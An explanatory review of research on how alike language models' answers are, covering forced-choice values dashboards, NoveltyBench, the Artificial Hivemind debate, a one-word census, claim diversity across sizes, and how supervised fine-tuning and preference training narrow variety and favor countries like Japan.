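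The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) extends the forced-choice method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. For countries, it asks whose growing influence the model would welcome more and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. It converts the choices into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. It reports clear differences in whom the models favor and trust. But it covers only leading models, so it can't test whether preferences converge with size. It also drops refusals and asks each question only once in each order, which makes close rankings less reliable.

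### Shared defaults don't prevent other answers

Models with similar default preferences may still be able to express different ones on request. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, whose default preferences were close to those of other models, to choose as various American politicians would. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

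This is a fairly easy test of steerability, because the internet has so much text about these politicians. The test also doesn't compare the simulated choices with the politicians' real ones. The correlations between politicians were all positive, which could reflect real common ground or some influence from the model's default.

### Training toward a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's default preferences directly. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lottery to discuss a public question. They based the simulated citizens on profiles from US census data that included age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each one to the Democrats or Republicans with equal probability. Six citizens then voted on each pair of outcomes.

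The votes became training targets for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. If *p* is the share of citizens who chose A, training minimized

loss = −p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities for the two answers. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the vote, so a 4–2 split should teach it to choose A about two-thirds of the time. A second term kept the model's internal activations close to their original values on ordinary text.

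After training on 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 test questions, up from 73.2%. Its preferences on American policy also moved away from the cluster of other models. This is good evidence that fairly modest fine-tuning can change a model's default preferences, at least in an 8-billion-parameter model.

The evidence that the new preferences generalize is weaker. The researchers built all the questions from the same 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The model could do well on the test by learning where each outcome ranks. Accuracy also measures only agreement with the majority's choice, so it can't show whether the model learned how divided the citizens were.

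The simulated citizens voted separately, without the discussion a real assembly is meant to provide, and another language model supplied all their opinions. Since tuned models often make members of a group too alike, the assembly may have disagreed less than six real Americans would. The experiment also didn't test whether the trained model could still answer as someone who disagreed with the assembly. If all developers trained their models toward this assembly, the models' default answers would differ from today's, but they would still be American and probably even more alike.

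## Sameness of answers to open-ended questions

A forced choice between two outcomes leaves a model little room to be original. When a user asks for a story, a name or a recommendation, a huge number of answers are acceptable, and a model could give a different one every time. Most tests of whether models vary their answers don't specify a culture, so they measure default answers more than steerability.

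### Counting distinct answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that should draw different answers from different people, such as a request for a riddle or a car recommendation. They wrote 100 and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each prompt ten times.

The main score is the number of distinct answers among the ten. Two answers count as distinct if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as distinct from the original. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgment. On the remaining 100, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix.

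| Family | Models, smallest to largest | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 5.66, 3.25, 3.03 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | 6.74, 5.10, 5.24, 2.49, 3.20 |
| Command R | R7B, R, R+ | 3.58, 2.68, 2.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 2.83, 2.81, 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 | Haiku, Sonnet | 1.94, 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | mini, full | 2.65, 2.88 |

The smallest model gave the most distinct answers in every family except GPT-4o. (Commercial models are ordered by product tier because the companies don't publish sizes.) The number of distinct answers doesn't fall steadily with size. Nearly all of Gemma's drop came between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest Llama gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion-parameter one. The Llama row mixes three releases, but Llama 3.1 alone fell from 5.24 at 8 billion parameters to 3.20 at 405 billion.

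Small models might look varied only because many of their answers are bad. To check this, Zhang and colleagues also calculated how useful ten answers would be to a user who, after each one, asks for another with probability *p* = 0.8:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ

Here *uᵢ* is the quality of answer *i* from 1 to 10, as rated by another model, or 0 if the answer repeats an earlier one. A model that gives the same answer ten times scores 1.8 if that answer is rated 8, while a model that gives ten different answers, each rated 4, scores 4.

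By this measure, the smallest Llama dropped to 2.81, below the 8-billion-parameter version's 3.76. Much of its variety was therefore probably worthless. But the smallest Gemma still scored highest in its family, at 4.63 compared with 3.77 for the largest, so its extra variety seems to be something a user would want.

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers varied more than those of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o responses printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. A system prompt asking for unique answers increased variety only slightly. Showing the models their earlier answers and asking for a different one raised all three to roughly the human level of variety, so they could produce other answers but rarely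 did by default.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, measures how similar answers are in meaning instead of counting distinct answers. It won a Best Paper Award at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each.

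When 25 leading models each answered the same request several times, the average similarity among a model's own responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

The appendix also covers smaller models, which makes it possible to check for an effect of size. In Qwen2.5, both repetition and similarity to GPT-4o rose at every step:

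| Qwen2.5 | Requests with average self-similarity above 0.9 | Average similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1% | 0.67 |
| 1.5B | 3% | 0.70 |
| 3B | 14% | 0.75 |
| 7B | 31% | 0.77 |
| 14B | 34% | 0.78 |
| 32B | 36% | 0.78 |
| 72B | 48% | 0.79 |

Part of the rise in the last column results from the rise in the middle column, much as noise can make small models' preferences look different. The pattern is less regular in Qwen3, where the share of requests that drew very repetitive answers rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 56% at 8 billion, then fell to 40% at 32 billion.

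In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the study and objected mainly to its baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared responses to the same request with responses to different requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. Any two relevant answers to the same request would easily exceed that, whether people or models wrote them.

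Schaeffer and colleagues' own baseline uses pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find such pairs in the original data, they had a language model label the idea in each response, and separately grouped the responses by their embeddings. Similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20% of the different-idea pairs found by the first method and 32% of those found by the second. The 0.8 threshold is therefore a poor test of whether two answers share an idea.

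But a real effect remains. In the original study, 61% of pairs of responses to the same request passed the threshold, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

The criticism also applies less to the comparison of model sizes than to the overall level of sameness. All the Qwen2.5 models answered the same requests, so the vocabulary of the requests can't explain why the largest model repeated itself more than the smallest. More consistent length and formatting in the largest model's answers might explain some of the difference.

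In the original study's best-known example, 25 models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 responses from the original project, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The two-cluster description was wrong. A single metaphor dominates and the remaining responses are spread across many rare ones, which is hardly more reassuring.

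Time was also an unusually favorable example because it had the least variety within models of 12 topics. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Better prompts helped somewhat here too. When the researchers asked for the work of a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable responses using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

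### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem of similarity thresholds by asking for one-word answers. It gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. After merging plurals and spelling variants, it counted two answers as the same only if they were the same word.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers from all models. The Sahara accounted for 99% of the answers for deserts, oak for 95% for trees, hammer for 95% for tools and carrot for 92% for vegetables. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

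Asking for a single word doesn't seem to cause this sameness. When the prompt didn't ask for one, oak was still the first tree named in 95% of replies. Names of people were an exception. The most common painter, for example, changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

Models also don't simply choose common words. If they picked among the observed answers in proportion to each word's frequency in English text, the top answer would average 12% rather than the actual 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. This fits the argument that something pushes dominant answers above their share of the training text, though a word's overall frequency doesn't measure how often writers use it as an example of a vegetable.

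### How surprisal works

To score how conventional each model is, Parikh uses answer-choice surprisal. For an answer *a*, it is

s(a) = −log₂ [(n_a + 1) / (N + V)]

where *n_a* is how many times all the other models gave that answer, *N* is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and *V* is the number of different answers. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

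In an invented example, the other 104 models give 832 answers for cheese, with 18 different cheeses among them. Cheddar appears 764 times and gouda 33 times. Then

s(cheddar) = −log₂(765/850) = 0.15 bits

s(gouda) = −log₂(34/850) = 4.64 bits

A model that answers "cheddar" six times and "gouda" twice averages 1.3 bits. Each additional bit means the other models are, on average, half as likely to give that model's answers.

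Actual scores, averaged over all categories, ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Wrong answers can also raise a model's score. Phi-4, for example, named a barometer as a type of weather, although most of its unusual answers in a hand-checked sample were valid.

### Compared with people

For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already asked American students to list examples and recorded which one each student gave first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For instance, only 31% of students listed oak as their first tree.

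The comparison is imperfect because the students listed many examples, while the models gave one at a time. Pooling eight answers per model also mixes repetition within models with agreement between them. But the gap was just as wide when each model got a single vote, with the top answer taking 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students' in the 14 categories with full human data. The students were all from American universities around 2004, and a broader population would probably have varied more.

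### Which models conform most?

Assistants from the major labs gave the most conventional answers. Models from leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese labs averaged 1.59. Small open models averaged 2.33, and models tuned by hobbyists or small companies to play characters averaged 2.50. Removing the small and character models from the panel made the remaining answers slightly more concentrated, so weak models weren't responsible for the sameness.

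Parikh notes that the panel as a whole can't separate size from release date or post-training. The full list of scores does allow a rough comparison, however, because it includes several families with very different sizes in the same generation:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20B: 1.88 | 120B: 1.32 |
| Nemotron 3 | 30B: 2.09 | 550B: 1.25 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B: 1.57 | 2.4T: 1.20 |
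| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 1.45 | 122B: 1.35 |
| Granite 4.2 | 8B: 1.72 | 30B: 1.69 |
| Hermes 4 | 70B: 3.68 | 405B: 2.48 |
| Hermes 3 | 70B: 1.81 | 405B: 1.95 |

The larger model was more conventional in six of the seven families. The differences in Qwen3.5 and Granite are too small to mean much, and the smaller Hermes 4 answered only 31 of the 96 prompts. Still, this agrees with the results from *NoveltyBench*, which used older models and a completely different measure.

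Reasoning had a similar effect. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 2.10 without reasoning and 1.54 with the default setting, and 22 of the 25 became more conventional with reasoning. Each model had the same parameters and training in both conditions, so differences in these can't explain the result. On SimBench, by contrast, extra reasoning barely changed how well models predicted human answers.

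The trend across releases differs by developer. OpenAI's models became more conventional, with scores falling from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conventional. Claude's score fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose to 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, although Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were back near 1.3. The six main developers together show no significant trend once small and flagship models are separated.

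DeepSeek V3.2 scored 3.23, twice as much as an earlier version that shares its original pretraining, so these scores can change a lot without a new base model. The study also examines the stage of training at which sameness appears.

### Separating size from release date

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested whether longer responses contain the same information, which one-word answers can't show. They used 27 models and 155 topics, 125 of them about people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, they used 200 different prompts, such as a request for an essay. They split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

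Their measure, Hill–Shannon diversity, uses the same formula as effective rank, applied to the share of a model's claims in each group. It gives an effective number of claims, so four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the diversity is about 2.6. The researchers also reduced the samples so that each covered about the same proportion of what a model might say. Otherwise they would have underestimated the diversity of the most varied models.

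They sorted the models into small (up to 8 billion parameters), medium, and large (27 billion or more), with one 7-billion-parameter Gemma counted as medium. Their regression gave each version of a model family its own baseline, so the effect of size comes from comparisons within one version, such as Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 27B. A difference between old and new generations is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of size.

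In this test, medium models had an estimated diversity of 910. Small models were 219 higher and large ones 186 lower, so a large model made about a third fewer effectively different claims than a small one of the same generation. But diversity rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Only Qwen did not improve. A comparison of an old small model with a new large one could therefore have gone either way.

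Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more, which narrows what they say about a topic. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes. The measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so a model that invented a new birthplace for Nelson Mandela in every essay would score higher than one that always gave the correct birthplace. Checking the claims before counting them would show how much of the small models' advantage comes from knowledge rather than mistakes.

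The effect of size also depends on the measure. When the researchers applied the embedding-based similarity measure from *Artificial Hivemind* to the same responses, they found no difference by model size and little change over time. Embeddings may be too coarse for this purpose. They gave a similarity of 0.94 to a sentence saying Claude Shannon was the father of information theory and another saying he was not.

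The rise in diversity over time and the census finding that most developers' models became more conventional can both be true, because a newer model might name an oak every time and still write a more detailed essay about trees. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 appear in both studies. Their surprisal fell from 2.06 to 1.63 to 1.47, yet GPT-5 made the most varied claims of any model that Wright and colleagues tested. The evidence on size is more consistent, since larger models tended to be less varied in one-word answers, in ordinary requests and in factual claims.

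### Do trees and metaphors matter for culture?

Most of these tests provide little direct evidence about culture. A model that always names an oak may still have learned which trees grow in Kenya and name one when the user mentions Kenya. The tests measure a model's default answer when the prompt doesn't favor one, and that default affects users who don't think to ask for anything else.

Some categories in the census are partly cultural. Zeus made up 96% of the answers for a mythological god, leaving at most 4% for gods from other traditions. But answers were least concentrated for virtues, the category closest to values. Honesty was the most common virtue with only 23% of answers, so strong agreement about trees doesn't imply equally strong agreement about morals.

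The models' shared answer also isn't always the American one. When naming a country, 66% of the students said the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and mostly chose Japan, France or Canada. Their answers to this question were more varied than the students' and unlike those of people from any one country, who would presumably tend to name their own.

Models from Chinese and American labs were almost equally conventional, which fits the earlier evidence that a developer's home country has little effect on default answers. However, every prompt was in English. If prompted in Chinese, the same models might agree on a different tree, or they might disagree more. *Artificial Hivemind* calls the river a Western-centric metaphor and predicts similar sameness in other languages, but tested neither idea.

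Parikh also found that asking for something unusual can lead to a new kind of sameness. When 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Naming a country in the prompt could similarly replace a global favorite with a national one. Veselovsky and colleagues found that stories became more alike when the prompt stated a country, which is some evidence for this.

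The most direct evidence about culture comes from Wright and colleagues, who compared the models' claims about local topics with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. In five of eight countries, the claims matched the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones, and in no country was the reverse true. Some of this is unsurprising because the prompts were in English, and prompts in the local language might have narrowed the gap. But an English speaker who asks about the Gwangju uprising, for example, will tend to get the version found in English sources.

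Giving the models web pages to draw on increased the diversity of their claims by about 70% on average. The benefit was larger for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from the other countries. It also tended to be larger where the search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across countries. The researchers ran all their searches from the United States, so they may have missed much of what local sources could have added.

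## Which training stage narrows the range of answers

Larger models tend to give less varied answers to open-ended questions, but size can't be the whole explanation. In the One-Word Census, one DeepSeek release gave much more unusual answers than an earlier release with the same pretraining. Researchers have therefore compared models at successive stages of training, from the base model to the finished assistant, to see which stage reduces the variety.

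### Covering every answer or settling on one

Training moves a model's distribution of answers, *Q*, toward a target distribution, *P*. A standard measure of the remaining mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

forward: KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

reverse: KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The forward divergence weights each answer by how common it is in the target. It becomes very large if the model almost never gives one of these common answers, so minimizing it pushes the model to cover them all. Researchers call this mass-covering. The reverse divergence weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so leaving an answer out adds little to it. Researchers call this mode-seeking, because a model can keep the divergence fairly low by settling on the most common answer, or mode.

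Suppose people split 60/40 on a question and a model gives the majority's answer 99% of the time. The forward divergence is 1.18 and the reverse is 0.46. If the model never gives the minority's answer, the forward divergence is infinite, but the reverse rises only to 0.51.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a model to assign high probability to the text in their data, which amounts to minimizing the forward divergence. In principle, both stages should preserve whatever disagreement the data contains. Preserving disagreement doesn't help much if the fine-tuning data contains little of it, for example because one or two other models wrote all the data.

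The choice of direction also matters less than one might expect from the names. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a model flexible enough to match a 60/40 target would end up at 60/40 under either one. The bigger problem is that preference training trains the model toward a target other than 60/40.

### How preference training turns 60/40 into 99/1

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new responses. Training then raises the average reward *r*, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

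maximize Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Solving for π gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is the starting probability multiplied by an exponential function of the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

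In an invented example, a model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and 60% of human raters prefer "yes". A standard reward model sets the difference in reward to the log-odds of that preference, ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. After training, the odds of "yes" are

(0.6/0.4) × exp(0.41/β)

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60% |
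| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

The raters in this example are exactly as divided as the model was before training. The disagreement disappears because training maximizes the average reward, and "yes" always gets a slightly higher reward than "no". If 60% of the raters had preferred "no", the model would instead have answered "no" 97% of the time when β is 0.1.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a model could learn one near-unanimous answer for Egyptians and another for Danes. Its answers would then differ between the two countries but no longer reflect the disagreement within each. This would resemble the national caricatures that some models produce when a prompt names a country.

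Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but experiments have found the predicted loss of variety. In an early study, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to the same prompt and between responses to different prompts (cited in Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*).

### Why so many answers are about Japan

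The most direct evidence about culture comes from *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026). They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 cultural topics without naming a country in any question, then translated them into 24 languages for a total of 31,680. A typical prompt asks what values shape family life in a place of the model's choice. Another model then extracts the countries mentioned in each answer.

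They first tested eight assistants in all 24 languages. About two-thirds of the time, the models chose a country where the prompt's language is official. This share ranged from 31% for English to 83% for Assamese, and models named fewer countries in languages with little text online. Among foreign countries, Japan came first for five of the eight models and the United States for two, with a tie for the eighth. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. A model whose survey answers lean Western may therefore still choose Japan when it gives an example of a culture.

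To find out where this preference comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions, using only the English questions. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341 and mentions of the United States from 299 to 343. These averages support their conclusion that tuning increases the concentration on both countries, but mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, while mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four.

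Part of the increase may also come from the tuned models answering more questions. The base models gave no usable answer to an average of 243 questions, compared with 13 for the tuned models. Japan's share of mentions among the 12 countries the paper reports still more than doubled, from 15% to 33%, but the United States' share rose only from 31% to 33%. The clearest effect of tuning in English is therefore a shift toward Japan.

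The tuned models named more countries than the base models, an average of 149 compared with 116, but spread their mentions less evenly. Average normalized entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and it fell in seven of the eight pairs. Counting only distinct countries would have made the tuned models look more diverse.

Entropy differed little between tuned models of different sizes. It was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.65 for the 70B version. It was between 0.60 and 0.62 for the three sizes of Qwen2.5, and slightly higher for the larger Gemma 2 than for the smaller one.

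### Supervised fine-tuning makes the largest change

The OLMo models show when the preference appears, because their developer published intermediate versions. This table gives the number of English questions without a usable answer, the mentions of each country and the entropy at each stage:

| Model and stage | No answer | Japan | United States | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 608 | 35 | 186 | 0.74 |
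| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 85 | 395 | 212 | 0.66 |
| Instruct, final | 41 | 478 | 171 | 0.64 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 88 | 453 | 213 | 0.66 |
| Think, final | 200 | 386 | 289 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 109 | 64 | 97 | 0.84 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 252 | 130 | 520 | 0.63 |
| Final | 53 | 163 | 566 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B, base | 155 | 61 | 216 | 0.77 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33 | 361 | 390 | 0.65 |
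| Final | 44 | 221 | 368 | 0.71 |

In every case, the largest drop in entropy came with supervised fine-tuning. Mentions of Japan rose elevenfold or more in Olmo 3, far more than the increase in answered questions can explain. The later steps had mixed effects and never restored the balance of the base model.

The favored country also varied. Fine-tuning made the smaller OLMo 2 overwhelmingly favor the United States, while the larger one came to favor both the United States and Japan. Without searching the fine-tuning data for both countries, it's hard to say whether the examples favor them or the models generalized from something else.

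The base models also needed a different prompt, so the researchers gave them four sample questions with answers. Two of the sample answers chose a country, and the researchers discarded responses that only repeated one of those countries. When they gave some of the tuned OLMo models the same prompt, Japan and the United States still tended to lead, so the prompt doesn't explain the difference.

### Post-training can also make models disagree

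Not every model converged on the same countries. After tuning, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned China 310 times, up from 32. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports a different test of the same pair of models, in which tuning also made Qwen favor China in international disputes.

Seven pairs of base and tuned models read short descriptions of conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. In separate questions, the models chose which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. The main analysis keeps only the 31 scenarios where models usually switched their choice between the two questions, as a real preference would require. Scores are log-odds, where 0 is neutral. On favoring China, base Qwen scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from neutral, while tuned Qwen scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1.

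The three Western developers' models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese developers' models moved toward it. With only seven developers, this pattern could easily arise by chance, and Qwen was the only model to end up clearly favoring China. Still, post-training made these models less alike, which we wouldn't expect if it simply homogenized them. This result also qualifies the finding from surveys that a developer's home country has little effect on a model's defaults. A developer's choices may matter more when a question directly concerns its own country.

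The prompt language also mattered for the French-made Mistral, whose score for favoring France rose from −1.46 in English to 0.45 in French. But that comparison is shaky, because with the English prompts the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates the bias, but they acknowledge that base models may have preferences that forced-choice questions don't reveal. Two studies of Olmo 3 disagree about whether something similar is true of the variety of answers.

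### Following Olmo 3 through training

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and prompts on contested topics. They collected 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning by the average distance between their embeddings. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the written reasoning.

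The Think and Instruct models go through the same three steps, but with different data. For Think, the fine-tuning data consists of reasoning written by two other models. For Instruct, it comes from a wider range of sources and includes no written reasoning. The RL-Zero models skip two steps and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows each change as a percentage of the base model's variety:

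| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in supervised fine-tuning, while a good part of Instruct's came in preference optimization. The stage at which a model loses variety therefore depends on the data as well as the method, although both models ended up with about a third of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that preference optimization had little effect on Think because its answers were already so similar.

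In the Instruct row, supervised fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety, and raised this to 62%. Further fine-tuning on broader data can therefore restore some variety. But the new data also differed in format and content, so the number of sources may not explain the increase. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same base model on the same prompts, with answers written by one, two or ten teachers.

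Think lost the most variety on prompts where people have different values or views. On prompts from PRISM, a collection that covers contested topics, its answers had 78% less variety than the base model's. The measure tracks variety in meaning and can't show which viewpoints disappeared, if any. The 16 answers still contradicted each other fairly often.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct responses on tasks with checkable answers, 83% of the loss remained for following precise instructions, 57 to 64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for one programming test. Researchers can't filter opinions for correctness in this way, so the closest check is to compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of real human answers.

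Turning off the written reasoning left the Think models' final answers about as similar to each other as before, while accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell by 18%. By contrast, most models in the One-Word Census gave less conventional answers with reasoning off. Both results can hold because the census scored how unusual an answer was among all models, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model's answers differed from each other.

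RL-Zero kept most of its variety but performed considerably worse than Think and Instruct. Its versions solved 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An automated judge also found its stories no better than the base model's, while Think's and Instruct's stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time. These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause a collapse in variety, but they leave open how to build an assistant that is both good and varied.

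### Does tuning create sameness or reveal it?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness begins in pretraining and that tuning mostly reveals and strengthens it. They used the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 responses to each from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, a set of tuned models built on Llama 3.1. The table gives the average similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical:

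| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning at both sizes in each family. The larger models' responses were slightly more alike at every stage, but the difference between sizes shrank from about 0.02 after fine-tuning to less than 0.01 at the end. Preference optimization raised the similarity of Tulu's responses by about 0.09, far more than the difference between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Fortier and colleagues call the later changes modest, which fits Olmo better than Tulu.

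The comparison leaves out the base models, so these figures alone can't show whether answers are already similar before tuning. Relevant answers to the same request can also have fairly high similarity even when their ideas differ, as critics of *Artificial Hivemind* pointed out.

The researchers therefore ran a more direct experiment with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 950 general examples plus 30 that taught it to write metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 covered the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuned model still repeated certain images, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt. On average, a topic's most common image appeared in 39% of its metaphors. Fine-tuning can thus bring out a preference that is absent from the fine-tuning examples.

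Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the topic's most common image, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12% of the model's metaphors. When it used an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't learn to use it. In a version of the experiment that updated all of the model's parameters, none of the 500 metaphors used the added food image.

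This is good evidence that tuning amplifies existing preferences more easily than it creates new ones. But the paper's conclusion that tuning can't introduce convergence is too strong, because the model did pick up a preference for the sandwich when just five to seven of about a thousand training examples contained it. Commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger, and if the same few models write many of the answers, an odd preference could easily appear more than seven times.

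The optimum formula gives a similar result for preference training. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.1% needs a reward advantage of about 6.9β over all the others to reach 50%. When β is 0.1, this advantage is 0.69, moderately more than the 0.41 in the yes/no example. Rare answers are at a disadvantage, but a consistent reward can still make them dominant.

### Getting the same answers from a base model

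Fortier and colleagues also made answers converge without any tuning. They asked three base models to complete a metaphor after a plain introduction, after three well-known metaphors, or after a cheerful opening typical of an assistant. Answers varied most after the plain introduction. After the assistant-style opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

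The base models had learned these associations before tuning, but their output also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained three common metaphors, 99% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river or a thief. With three less conventional ones, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 other images. A base model can continue either clichéd or unusual writing, so an assistant-style opening may determine which kind it continues. Pretraining text may also include chatbot conversations, in which case such an opening would elicit patterns from earlier tuned models.

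Tuning also changes which answer is most common. Base Olmo most often compared time to a thief, but in the paper's published examples, every tuned version compares it to a river. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that tuning doesn't always preserve the base model's favorite metaphor, and suggest that a base model has several preferences that different prompts or training data can bring out.

This explanation accounts for the preference for Japan less well. The base models in that study were shown several sample questions and answers before answering, much like the prompts that made base models repeat familiar metaphors. Yet the OLMo base models mentioned Japan only 35 to 64 times in 1,320 questions, so a question-and-answer format evidently wasn't enough to bring out the preference. An easy further test would be to add an assistant-style opening to the country questions.

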